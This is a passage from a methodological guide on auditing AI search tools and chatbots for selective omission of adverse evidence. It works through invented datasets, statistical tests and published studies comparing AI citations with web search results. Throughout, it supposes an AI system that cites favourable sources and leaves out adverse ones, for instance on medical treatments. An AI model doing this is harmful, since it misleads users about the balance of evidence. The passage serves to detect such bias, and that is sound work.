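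Suppose the auditor finds 20 relevant sources for every question in the invented data set, of which 6 are adverse. For an answer with six citations, the chance of citing no adverse sources is C(14, 6) / C(20, 6), which is 3,003 / 38,760, or 7.7%. The earlier figure of 11.8% was higher because its formula allowed the tool to pick the same source twice.

That is above the conventional 5% threshold. With seven adverse sources in the pool, the chance would fall to 4.4%. Even then, an auditor who applied the threshold separately to 200 even-handed answers would expect to flag about nine of them.

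Adding up the answers gives a much stronger test. Each answer should contain 6 × 6/20, or 1.8, adverse citations on average, so 200 answers should contain 360. The invented data contain 300. To judge whether chance could explain the shortfall, the auditor needs the variance for each answer, which is

n × (K/N) × (1 − K/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1)

This comes to 0.93 per answer and 186 for all 200. The standard deviation is the square root of 186, or 13.6, so the observed count is about 4.4 standard deviations below the expected one. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a shortfall this large in fewer than one audit in 100,000. But related questions tend to draw on the same sources, and correcting for this, using what is called the design effect, would weaken the result.

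The omission is smaller than the strength of the evidence for it might suggest. The tool cited 300 of the 1,200 adverse sources in the 200 pools (25%) and 900 of the 2,800 favourable ones (32%). The odds of citation are 300 to 900 for an adverse source and 900 to 1,900 for a favourable one, which gives an odds ratio of 0.70.

The number of one-sided answers provides a second check. Random selection from these pools would leave about 15 or 16 answers without an adverse citation, but the invented data have 60. Even a tool with an odds ratio of 0.70 on every question would produce fewer than 30. The tool in the invented data must therefore omit adverse evidence unevenly, dropping all of it on some questions and citing plenty on others. An auditor who found this pattern should look at what the one-sided answers have in common.

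The invented data also show why the auditor should repeat the test without the tool's extra citations. Suppose that two of the six citations in every answer are favourable pages that the independent search missed. The search then found only 18 of the 20 sources for each question, including all 6 adverse ones, and the tool cited four of those 18. An even-handed selection would include 4 × 6/18, or 1.33, adverse sources per answer, for a total of 267. The tool cited 300, more than expected.

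On these figures, the tool did not avoid the adverse sources that the search found. The shortfall in the merged pool comes entirely from the 400 favourable pages that only the tool found. The tool may have searched specifically for favourable evidence, or the auditor's search may have been poor at finding it. A wider search would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Keeping the questions separate

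Combining the sources from all questions and comparing overall citation rates can make an even-handed tool look biased if questions with more adverse evidence also have larger source pools.

In another version of the invented data, 100 treatments are obscure and have ten relevant sources each, one of which is adverse. The other 100 are controversial and have 30 relevant sources each, half of which are adverse. The tool cites six sources per answer, regardless of whether they are adverse, so it cites 60% of the sources on each obscure treatment and 20% of those on each controversial one.

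| Invented data | Adverse sources cited | Favourable sources cited | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 obscure treatments | 60 of 100 (60%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 1.00 |
| 100 controversial treatments | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 300 of 1,500 (20%) | 1.00 |
| All treatments in one pool | 360 of 1,600 (23%) | 840 of 2,400 (35%) | 0.54 |

There is no serious omission, despite the odds ratio of 0.54. The ratio is low because most of the adverse sources concern treatments with so much evidence that the tool could cite only a fifth of it.

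The Mantel-Haenszel method, a standard technique in epidemiology, avoids this error by comparing sources only with others on the same question. For each question, the auditor counts the adverse sources that the tool cited (a) and did not cite (b), and the favourable sources that it cited (c) and did not cite (d). The combined odds ratio is the sum of a × d/N across questions divided by the sum of b × c/N, where N is the number of sources in each question's pool. In the example above, it equals 1. The corresponding significance test sums the observed counts, expected counts and variances across questions. The earlier figure of 4.4 standard deviations was calculated this way.

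For the original invented data, in which the pools are alike, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio would be between 0.72 and 0.75, depending on how the adverse citations are distributed among the answers. This is close to the simple figure of 0.70. The method makes a large difference only when the pools vary in both size and composition, as real pools probably do.

### Adjusting for other reasons to cite a source

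Adverse sources may differ from favourable ones in ways that affect any system's choices. For instance, they may be older, rank lower in search results or appear in technical journals instead of on hospital websites. Regression can separate these influences from the effect of side. Each row of the data is one source in one question's pool, and the outcome is whether the answer cited it:

log odds of citation = question baseline + β × adverse + effects of search rank, date, source type and length

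The baseline has the same purpose as the Mantel-Haenszel method, since it compares sources only with others on the same question. The odds ratio for adverse sources, compared with favourable ones of the same rank, age, type and length, is e^β.

The search rank should come from the independent search. If the audited system's own ranking pushes adverse pages down, adjusting for that ranking would hide the bias the auditor is looking for. The independent search may also be biased, so the auditor should report the result with and without the rank adjustment.

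Two studies of scientific papers have used a regression like this. Urlings and colleagues studied papers on bisphenol A, treating each opportunity for a paper to cite an earlier one as a separate observation. Much the same team had already used the method in *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017), which examined research on whether chlorinated pools cause childhood asthma.

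| | Bisphenol A | Swimming and asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the pool | 169 | 36 |
| Possible citations | 12,432 | 570 |
| Citations made | 808 (6.5%) | 191 (34%) |
| Odds ratio for papers that supported the hypothesis of harm | 1.57 | 1.8 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.29 to 1.92 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Odds ratio for papers that shared an author with the citing paper | 5.1 | 5.2 |

The confidence intervals show the range of odds ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The estimate for swimming is larger but much less certain, and Duyx and colleagues describe it as not robust. In both fields, citation was far more strongly associated with shared authorship than with the direction of the findings. If scientists who believe in the hypothesis publish more papers and cite themselves, this could explain part of the apparent preference for supportive results. AI systems have no papers of their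 own to cite, but a preference for familiar websites could have a similar effect.

Adjustment can raise or lower the estimate. When Urlings and colleagues adjusted for study design, the odds ratio for statistically significant results fell from 1.57 to 1.48, while the odds ratio for the authors' conclusions rose from 1.57 to 1.65.

Liu and colleagues have come close to running this regression on AI answers. Studies cited in at least one chatbot answer were newer than the rest, had about twice as many participants and attracted more citations per year. When the team considered these characteristics together with whether each study was free to read, only the number of participants clearly mattered. With each doubling of that number, the odds that a chatbot would cite the study rose by 50%.

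Large trials are usually more reliable, so this preference may be reasonable, but it could still bias the evidence the chatbots cite. If the small trials of a drug were encouraging and the large ones disappointing, the chatbots would tend to cite the disappointing ones. The regression had no variable for the direction of each study's result. Adding one would make it a test for selective omission.

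Regression is less informative without a pool of available articles. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations from twelve AI search models and found that the news outlets they cited leaned left. The regressions controlled for each question's topic, wording and purpose, but the data did not include the articles that each model could have cited but did not, so the skew might reflect either the models' selection or the range of articles available on those questions. An outlet's political leaning also does not establish which side a particular article supports, since a left-leaning newspaper can report evidence against a left-wing policy.

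### What overlap with search results measures

Most published comparisons between AI citations and search results measure overlap and do not label which side each source supports. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of sources in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists of nine sources that share three have a similarity of 3/15, or 0.20. Rank-biased overlap also runs from 0 to 1, but gives more weight to agreement near the top. It is a weighted average of the proportions of sources that the lists share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with the largest weights on the shortest of these.

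Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) carried out one of the largest of these comparisons in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*. They assembled 11,500 queries, including 5,000 that represent ordinary searches, 1,000 debate questions, and others about products, local services and general knowledge. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they submitted each query to Google Search and to Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search on, and collected Google's AI Overview if there was one. All three returned sources for 7,439 queries, with an average of about nine sources each. The team counted only the first page of ordinary search results, since users rarely look further.

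They also repeated 100 of the queries to measure the noise floor, which is how much a system's sources differ between two runs of the same query.

| Comparison | Queries | Jaccard similarity | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search and AI Overviews | 7,439 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Google Search and Gemini | 7,439 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 7,439 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Google Search and Bing | 100 | not given | 0.14 |
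| Google Search, run twice | 100 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| AI Overviews, run twice | 100 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, run twice | 100 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Random variation cannot explain the low figures in the first three rows. Gemini's sources overlapped about three times as much with those from a second Gemini run as with those from Google Search. On the debate questions, where omitting one side would matter most, the similarity between Gemini and Google Search was only 0.11.

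The web has many adequate pages on most subjects, and different systems choose different ones, so this low overlap does not show that Gemini withholds much of what Google Search would show. Google and Bing had a rank-biased overlap of 0.14, which is lower than Google Search's overlap with either of Google's AI products. An auditor who treated low overlap as evidence of omission would have to conclude that Bing omits more than Gemini, or, starting from Bing, that Google does. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), which reviews such audits, similarly treats a citation as a product of each engine's own search and attribution choices, not as a direct measure of a page's quality.

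High overlap does not rule out selective omission either. Suppose an independent search returns eight sources, two of them adverse, and an answer cites only the six favourable ones. The Jaccard similarity is 6/8, or 0.75, which is higher than the similarity between the sources AI Overviews cited on two runs of the same query, but the answer has left out all the adverse evidence. No level of overlap can therefore reveal selective omission, and a test for it has to compare how the system treats favourable and adverse sources.

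Small changes to the wording of a query also affect overlap. Grossman and colleagues made cosmetic edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's", shortening "United States" to "U.S." or removing a question mark. The rank-biased overlap between results for the original and edited queries was 0.49 for AI Overviews, down from 0.69 for two identical queries. For Google Search it fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and for Gemini it barely changed, at 0.50. An auditor comparing two systems should therefore use exactly the same wording for both, down to the punctuation.

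Auditors should also run the independent search at about the same time as they collect the AI's answers. For *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries on Google Search and five AI search systems, then repeated them about two months later. The Jaccard similarity between the two runs was 0.45 for Google Search and 0.18 for AI Overviews. An auditor who did the two steps in different months could mistake ordinary turnover in search results for omission.

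Different sources can give the reader similar information. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to identify the main concepts that the answers and search results covered for each query. On average, the five AI systems covered between 71% and 78% of these concepts and Google Search covered 78%, although more than 40% of the links in AI Overviews did not appear in the first 100 search results. However, an answer can cover the same topics and still be unbalanced, for example by mentioning side effects only to dismiss them.

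### When a publisher blocks the crawler

Grossman and colleagues noticed that Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, although Google Search and AI Overviews each cited every one of them for at least 20 queries. They include the BBC, Reuters and The New York Times, and the scientific publishers Nature, Wiley and ScienceDirect. Gemini omitted them because all 21 block Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites opt out of having their pages used to train future Gemini models or to support Gemini's answers.

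Blocking of this kind can innocently explain a missing source, but it can look like selective omission if it affects a larger share of the adverse evidence than of the favourable evidence. In the invented data, suppose that journals that block the crawler hold four of the six adverse sources on each treatment and two of the fourteen favourable ones. The tool can then reach only 14 sources per treatment, two of them adverse. If it chose among these without regard to side, it would cite about 171 adverse sources in 200 answers, compared with the 360 expected from the full pool. This gap would be more than three times as large as the one in the original invented data.

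Websites state their crawler rules in a public file called robots.txt, so an auditor can check them. The auditor can then exclude blocked pages from the test's pool or add blocking to the regression as another characteristic. Readers of the answer still see too little adverse evidence, which the auditor should report, but the remedy would involve access to publishers' content rather than how the system weighs the two sides.

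Checking a site's robots.txt file does not always explain why an AI tool left the site out. Google says that blocking Google-Extended has no effect on AI Overviews, yet Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely than Google Search to cite sites that block it. Xu and colleagues point to other controls that publishers could use to keep their pages out of AI Overviews, but only by also restricting how those pages appeared in ordinary search. An auditor who searches only Google could miss some of these pages, which is another reason to search with several tools.

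An audit for selective omission could adapt the regression behind the finding about AI Overviews. For each query, Grossman and colleagues listed every source that at least one of the three Google systems had returned and recorded which systems had cited it. They gave each query its own baseline (a fixed effect) so that the regression compared sources within the same query. The regression estimated how four characteristics of a website changed its chances of being cited by AI Overviews or Gemini relative to Google Search: its popularity, its subject category, whether its address ended in .edu and whether it blocked the crawler.

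Both AI products were less likely than Google Search to cite popular websites and those of governments and educational institutions. The regression did not include which side each source supported. If judges labelled the sources by side, an auditor could add that label to the model and estimate whether an AI product was less likely than Google Search to cite adverse sources. The estimate would be relative, as Grossman and colleagues say of their own results, because the data would omit any source that none of the three systems returned.

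### The case of medical AI Overviews

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) applied the comparison to health questions, where missing adverse evidence could cause harm. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench into Google. HealthBench is a set of realistic medical conversations that OpenAI compiled. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions, and the team compared the sources in each overview with the first five ordinary search results.

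Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews cited 44.4% of those top five results (6,412 of 14,443 sources). This percentage isn't directly comparable with the result from Grossman and colleagues, who used Jaccard similarity. That measure divides the number of shared sources by the number in the two sets combined, which was 31,688 in the study by Agnoli and colleagues. The resulting similarity of 0.202 is close to the 0.18 that Grossman and colleagues reported for AI Overviews and Google Search.

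The types of source also differed. The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, accounted for 8.0% of the search results and 4.7% of the overviews' citations; for the UK's National Health Service, the shares were 3.1% and 1.5%. The commercial health sites WebMD and Healthline had slightly larger shares in the overviews. The overviews' sources also scored lower on four of six credibility measures, such as whether a page named a qualified author or disclosed its funding, but all the differences were small.

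These shifts could affect the balance of evidence, for example if commercial sites say less about a treatment's risks than hospitals do. Agnoli and colleagues did not label which side each source supported, so their data cannot show whether that happened.

They did measure omission in another way. Doctors had listed what a good answer to each HealthBench question should include and avoid, and a language model graded the overviews against these lists. The overviews earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness. Of the points they lost for accuracy, 89% were due to missing content and 11% to errors. Some of this is due to brevity, because the overviews averaged 283 words and the doctors' lists were designed for slightly longer answers. To look for selective omission, an auditor could sort the listed items into those that favour a treatment and those that count against it, then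 compare how often the overviews left out each kind.

The study also found that overviews that cited no sources scored about as well for accuracy and completeness (40.4%) as those that did (39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer and then look for matching links. If so, citations are a poor guide to the evidence behind an answer, and an overview could describe a drug's risks accurately while linking only to favourable pages. The auditor should therefore check whether the text mentions each adverse finding in the pool, as well as whether the answer links to its source.

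### Comparing the direction of answers and search results

Kirsten and colleagues labeled search results by the side they took, though for a different purpose. They selected questions that allow only a yes, a no or a mixed answer, and used a language model to classify both the AI answers and each of Google's first ten results. The AI systems gave a clear yes or no 74% of the time, while all ten search results agreed for only 16% of the questions.

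Readers of the AI answers therefore often saw one verdict where the search results disagreed. This can be reasonable, because a good answer can weigh conflicting pages and reach a conclusion. Some of the disagreement may also have been superficial, since the researchers classified search results using only titles and short snippets. Between 9% and 27% of the AI verdicts changed when the researchers asked again five minutes later, even with the systems set to minimize random variation where possible.

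The study did not check which of the conflicting results each answer cited. An auditor who had the answers' links and a label for each page could apply the hypergeometric test to each question. The changing verdicts would complicate this, because a source that is adverse to a "yes" is favourable to a later "no". The auditor would therefore need to label the sources separately for each answer, based on its conclusion.

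## Estimating how much relevant evidence never appeared

A candidate pool contains only sources that the auditor or the AI system found. Both may have missed relevant evidence, and an auditor who ignores this may misjudge what an even-handed answer would cite. Ecologists, who similarly cannot catch every animal in a lake or forest, estimate what they missed by comparing two catches or by counting the species that turned up only once or twice. Both methods also work for sources and claims, but only a comparison with a second, independent source of evidence can reveal what an AI system never mentions.

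### Comparing two searches

In 1896, the biologist Johannes Petersen wanted to know how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. His method, capture-recapture, is to catch some fish, mark them, release them and make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

An auditor can treat two searches as two catches. Suppose each search returns nine relevant sources and they share three. The second search found a third of the first search's sources. If it also found a third of all the relevant sources that exist, its nine sources are a third of the total:

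total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 9 × 9 / 3 = 27

The two searches found 15 of an estimated 27 sources, so about 12 remain unseen. Multiplying the six sources that only A found by the six that only B found, then dividing by the three that both found, gives the same figure. An overlap this small is realistic, since Google Search and AI Overviews typically share a similar proportion of their sources.

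But with only three shared sources, the estimate is very uncertain. Chapman's formula, a standard correction for small samples, gives a total of 24 instead of 27. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) derives the probability of each possible number of missed items. If both searches try to find everything, its formulas give an average of 16 missed sources, with a standard deviation about as large. If each search stops at exactly nine, as a page of results might, the average rises to 49 and the standard deviation is undefined, because such a small overlap barely limits how large the total could be. An auditor therefore needs longer lists, or results pooled from many similar questions, to get a useful estimate.

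### What makes the estimate too high or too low

The formula depends on several assumptions, and an auditor can usually predict which way a failure will push the result.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| The searches are independent | Both favour the same well-known sites | Too low |
| The searches are independent | Each specialises in a different kind of site | Too high |
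| All sources are equally easy to find | Some are hard for any search to find | Too low |
| The auditor matches sources correctly | One study with two addresses counts as two | Too high |
| The auditor matches sources correctly | Two similar studies count as one | Too low |
| Every listed source is relevant | Each list has irrelevant pages that the other lacks | Too high |

Matching errors matter most when the overlap is small. If the auditor fails to recognize one of the three shared sources, the estimate rises from 27 to about 40. If the auditor wrongly counts a fourth source as shared, the estimate falls from 27 to about 20.

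On the web, the estimate is likely to be too low because the searches depend on each other. Search engines all find prominent pages more easily than obscure ones, so a source that one engine finds is more likely to appear in another's results. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most badly when a group of items is much harder to find than the rest. Both searchers can then miss nearly the whole group and still conclude that they have found almost everything.

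### How systematic reviewers have used it

Medical researchers have used capture-recapture to check whether systematic reviews missed studies. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) looked for clinical trials published in the journal Diabetic Medicine over almost eleven years, searching the Medline database and, separately, going through the journal by hand. One method found 150 articles and the other 123, with 115 in common, which gives an estimated total of about 160. The two methods together found 158, so about two were missing, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 6.

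This case was favourable because the journal had a limited number of articles and the two methods failed for different reasons. The hand search failed through human error, and Medline through poor indexing. Two web search engines are unlikely to be as independent.

A capture-recapture estimate can be unreliable even when its confidence interval is narrow. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* (Stelfox, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a review of trauma care in which searches of Medline and Embase left 174 articles to read in full. The team estimated a total of 186, with a confidence interval of 180 to 194. They then found exactly 12 more articles in a third database, CINAHL, bringing the total to the estimated 186. But when they recalculated using all three databases, the estimate rose to 236, well outside the earlier interval. CINAHL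 specialises in nursing and allied health, so it may cover a group of articles that are rarely in the other two. The problem was smaller for studies that met the review's final criteria, where the team had found 40 and estimated that three were missing.

Some researchers have proposed using the method to decide when to stop searching. Kastner, Straus and colleagues tested this on a review with 42 potentially relevant articles at the full-text stage and estimated that 49 existed. They called for more studies before reviewers rely on the method. Loe and Jensen applied it to the bibliographies of literature reviews in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) and suggested a similar stopping rule.

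With three or more lists, analysts can fit a model that allows for some dependence between searches, but the choice of model can greatly change the estimate. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two reviews for which researchers estimated the number of missing articles in two ways. A model chosen by hand gave 82 for the first review and 140 for the second, while an automated method gave 127 and 188.

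### A separate estimate for each side

To look for selective omission, an auditor should estimate the amounts of favourable and adverse evidence separately. A single total would hide any difference between them and violate the capture-recapture assumption that all sources are equally easy to find. This use of capture-recapture on AI answers is a proposal.

It could help with the version of the invented data where two of the six citations in each answer are favourable pages that the auditor's independent search missed.

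| Invented data, 200 questions | Favourable | Adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by the tool | 900 | 300 |
| Found by the independent search | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| On both lists | 500 | 300 |
| Estimated total | 4,320 | 1,200 |
| Estimated number that both missed | 1,520 | 0 |

The merged candidate pool contains 2,800 favourable sources and 1,200 adverse ones, so 30% of it is adverse. The auditor's search missed a larger share of the favourable sources, so adding the estimated missing sources lowers the adverse share to 22%. The tool's citations are 25% adverse, which is below the original 30% but above the corrected 22%, so the tool no longer appears to neglect adverse evidence.

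That conclusion depends on the assumptions. If the tool deliberately looked for favourable pages in places the independent search did not cover, 4,320 is too high. The estimate of zero missing adverse sources is also suspect, because the formula always gives zero when one list contains all of the other. Webster and Kemp's version gives three, but neither formula can account for adverse reports that both searches were almost certain to miss.

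### Sources that appear once or twice

A second group of methods needs only one list, if it records how often each item appeared. In the early 1940s, after trapping butterflies in Malaya for two years, the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet wondered how many new species he would find in another two. The best clue is the number of species caught only once or twice. These were nearly missed, so if there are many of them, there are probably many others that he never caught.

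Suppose the auditor picks one of the invented questions whose answer had no adverse citation and asks the tool that question ten times. The ten answers contain 60 citations to 12 sources. Two sources appear once, one appears twice, and the other nine appear at least three times each.

Chao's lower bound, which the statistician Anne Chao devised, estimates the minimum number of unseen sources. If f₁ sources appear once and f₂ appear twice, it is

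f₁² / (2 × f₂) = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2

The tool therefore has at least about 14 sources that it would cite in reply to this question.

Coverage is the estimated share of everything a source would say, weighted by how often it says it, that a sample has already captured. With n citations in total, its formula is

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

For the invented answers, the estimated coverage is 1 − (2/60) × (118/120), or 97%. If the auditor asked again, about 97% of the citations would probably go to sources already on the list. Coverage is high even though two of the 14 sources are missing, because the tool rarely cites those two.

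Matching errors can badly distort these estimates because they rely on the rarest items. If the source that appeared twice had a different address each time, the auditor might count it as two sources. Four sources would then appear once and none twice, and Chao's formula would divide by zero. A modified version for such cases would estimate six unseen sources. Both formulas also treat citations as independent, but citations in the same answer often are not.

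### Why high coverage cannot rule out suppression

The candidate pool for this invented question has 20 sources, 14 favourable and six adverse. The tool's estimated repertoire is also 14 sources. If these are the 14 favourable ones, the estimate is right and coverage is 97%, yet the tool omits all the adverse evidence. Asking the question another thousand times would bring coverage close to 100% without returning any adverse sources.

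Repeated sampling can estimate only how much evidence a system would eventually cite. The estimate relies on counts of sources that appear once or twice, so a source the system would never cite has no effect on it.

In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to name diseases, 50 at a time, in 3,000 separate queries. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, named 763 diseases that matched entries in a medical database. A related estimator predicted that the model could name no more, but the database lists 11,872. The model might have named others in response to a different prompt. In a similar test with mathematical theorems, clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised both the number of theorems named and the estimated total.

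When Li and colleagues hid between half and three quarters of the theorem responses, the estimator closely predicted how many new theorems the hidden responses contained. However, it can be accurate about a model's future answers without giving any information about what those answers will always omit.

Adding AI systems helps only if one of them finds what the others miss. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, illustrate this with an imaginary conference at which three AI reviewers select 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The first two reviewers each find 30 acceptable papers that nobody else selects, and they share six that the third reviewer misses. The two-list formula gives 30 × 30 / 6, or 150, acceptable papers that all three missed. Chang and Zhang prove that this is a minimum if the reviewers' choices are not negatively correlated. In that case,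 the reviewers found at most 44% of the acceptable papers, but the share could be as low as 13%, because the overlap puts no upper limit on the number of good papers that no AI reviewer would ever select.

The experts can estimate how many relevant papers the AI reviewers missed by reading a random sample of the papers they rejected. Reading 192 of the 800 rejected papers would give an estimate to within 50 papers, with 95% confidence. An auditor could do the same with a closed collection, such as a trial registry, but not with the web, because nobody has a list of all web pages to sample from.

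Where experts have already compiled a reference list, it can serve as the second source. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026)

 used a list of this kind to check AI agents that search the scientific literature. Each agent ran five times with the same prompt, looking for up to 20 early papers on how a heart protein binds calcium. The best agent in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Opus 4.8, missed about half of the experts' references on average, and its runs recovered anywhere from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 was much more consistent but recovered only 38.9%. An auditor who judged completeness by how well repeated runs agreed would have preferred the agent that missed more.

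### Comparing AI claims with web search

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary web pages as the second source. It tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI families on 155 topics, which included nuclear weapons, free speech, and people and events from 12 countries. Each model answered 200 prompts per topic, such as requests for essays, once from memory and once with extracts from web pages. This produced 1.7 million responses.

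A language model split the responses into 70 million claims, and a second model grouped claims that implied each other. The team did the same with up to 40 Google results for each topic. They then calculated the diversity of each set of claims:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. A model that makes 100 claims equally often scores 100. If it devotes half its output to one of them and divides the rest evenly among the other 99, it scores only about 20.

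Wright and colleagues matched the samples by coverage. Matching them by number of claims would be misleading, because a sample large enough to capture nearly everything a repetitive model would say may miss much of what a more varied one would. For each topic, they estimated every sample's coverage with the formula given earlier. They then randomly discarded claims, a method ecologists call rarefaction, until each model's coverage fell to that of the least complete sample.

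Web search had an average diversity of 3,110, at least 18.7% higher than the 2,621 of GPT-5, the most diverse model. The 18.7% is a lower bound because the search samples generally had much lower coverage than the models' samples, and discarding claims can reduce coverage but not increase it. A more complete set of search results would probably have contained more distinct claims. The searches were also basic, using only the topic's name as the query.

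Errors in grouping claims could have the opposite effect. An AI judge found that 13.79% of the ungrouped claims it examined belonged in an existing group. Each error makes a set of claims look more diverse than it is. If web pages by many authors vary more in wording than one model's answers do, these errors may have inflated the score for search more than the scores for the models.

Newer models were generally more diverse, except in the Qwen family. Giving models extracts from web pages raised their average diversity from about 940 to about 1,600, so part of the gap depends on whether a system searches the web.

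Lower diversity alone does not show that a system selects claims by side. Suppose one system makes five claims for a policy and five against it, while another makes 18 for and two against, and each system makes all its claims equally often. The second system is twice as diverse but much less balanced. A model can also lose diversity by dropping rare claims from both sides at the same rate, which is closer to brevity than to selective omission.

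An auditor could test for selection by labelling each claim as favourable or adverse, then comparing the diversity of the model's claims with that of web search within each group. If the model had 80% of the diversity of search among favourable claims but only 40% among adverse ones, its lack of diversity would depend on which side the claims supported. Wright and colleagues did not label claims this way, but they have published their data.

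They did find that, for five of the eight countries they examined, the models' claims reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia. In a dispute between an English-speaking country and another one, a preference for English sources could leave out much of the other country's case, even if the model did not select claims by which side they supported.

### Narrow sets of answers

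*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) compared the people that ten models named with lists on Wikipedia. The models were asked to name or write about a well-known member of one of six professions, such as a physicist or a composer. Each model answered every prompt 100 times, which gave 6,000 responses per profession. Together, the models named 70 of the 1,077 physicists on Wikipedia's list, or 6%. The share of each list that they named ranged from 2% for composers to 24% for women philosophers.

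Kirsten and colleagues call these percentages upper bounds because Wikipedia's lists are incomplete. This is reasonable if the models are no more likely to name people missing from the lists than people on them.

Llama 4 chose Stephen Hawking for all 100 of its short articles about a well-known physicist. Because no name appeared only once, the coverage formula would give 100% for those answers, even though the list had more than a thousand other names. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, had little effect on how many people the models named.

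The lists have no favourable or adverse side, so the results show narrowness rather than selective omission. But a model that repeats the same few standard examples would give one-sided answers to a contested question if those examples all supported the same conclusion.

The models could name many more people than they usually did. When Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 to name a physicist, excluding everyone it had already mentioned, it gave 97 valid names in 100 attempts. All ten models together produced only 70 physicists from Wikipedia's list in 6,000 ordinary responses, although some of the 97 may not be on that list. Estimates from repeated sampling therefore apply only to the wording the auditor used, because a different prompt may readily produce sources that never appeared.

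## Asking the same question in different ways

An auditor can also repeat a question, in the same or different words, and compare the answers. There are five ways to do so, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Test | What the auditor changes | What a difference between answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeat | Nothing | How much the answers vary by chance |
| Neutral paraphrase | The words, but not their slant | That incidental wording affects the answer |
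| Opposed-framing pair | The answer the question leans towards | That the system follows the user's slant |
| Direct request | After a neutral question, the auditor asks for the adverse evidence | That the system could have supplied what it left out |
| Change of language | The language of the question | That the available evidence, or the system's use of it, differs between languages |

### Repeats and paraphrases as a baseline

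Asking a question repeatedly in the same words measures how much the answers vary by chance. Without that baseline, an auditor who changes the wording and gets a different answer cannot tell whether the new wording caused the change. The chance variation can be considerable, since Kirsten and colleagues found that verdicts changed when they repeated the same yes-or-no questions.

To measure the noise floor, the auditor repeats the same question in a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The auditor should also alternate these repeats with the reworded versions. If the auditor ran all the repeats on Monday and all the rewordings on Friday, changes on the web during the week would look like an effect of wording.

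Both versions of a question need to be asked repeatedly, because one may produce more variable answers than the other. Suppose a system is asked "Does this drug work?" In 90% of runs it concludes that the drug works, and in 10% that the evidence is uncertain. For "Does this drug not work?", the figures are 70% and 30%. Two answers to the first question agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two answers to the second agree 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). An answer to the first question agrees with an answer to the second 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).

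An auditor who repeated only the first question would report that framing reduced agreement by 16 percentage points. One who repeated only the second would find, absurdly, that opposed questions produce more agreement than identical ones. The right baseline is the average of the two repeat rates, 70%, which leaves a gap of four points. In general,

average repeat agreement − agreement across versions = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

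where pᵢ and qᵢ are the chances of conclusion i under the two versions. The gap is zero only if both versions lead to each conclusion equally often. Because the formula squares the differences, a small gap can hide a large shift. In the example, the chance of hearing that the drug works fell by 20 points, but agreement fell by only four.

Neutral paraphrases provide a second baseline. Reversing a question's slant also changes its wording, and a change in wording can affect the answer by itself, as Grossman and colleagues found with cosmetic edits to search queries. Before attributing a difference to slant, an auditor should therefore show that it is larger than the difference between two neutral paraphrases.

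Paraphrases are easy to write. To check how often its models search the web for election news, Anthropic wrote three versions of each of more than 200 questions about the US midterms. One question asked who was running, and a variant asked which candidates had officially filed. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 searched in 92% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 95%. These figures don't measure how the models used the results.

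### Opposed questions about the same medical trials

An opposed-framing pair is two versions of a question that suggest opposite answers while the evidence stays the same. The evidence rarely stays the same on the open web, because a search for a drug's failures returns different pages from a search for its successes. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *This Treatment Works, Right?* by giving the models the evidence directly.

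The study used 368 Cochrane reviews and the abstracts of the clinical trials in each, about five per review. Sixteen templates turned each review into pairs of questions. Some pairs were plain, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Others mentioned a relative, a doctor or online testimonials that had praised or criticized the treatment. Four of the templates formed a conversation in which the user became steadily more convinced. The templates produced 5,888 pairs in technical language, and another 726 pairs used simpler words, for a total of 6,614.

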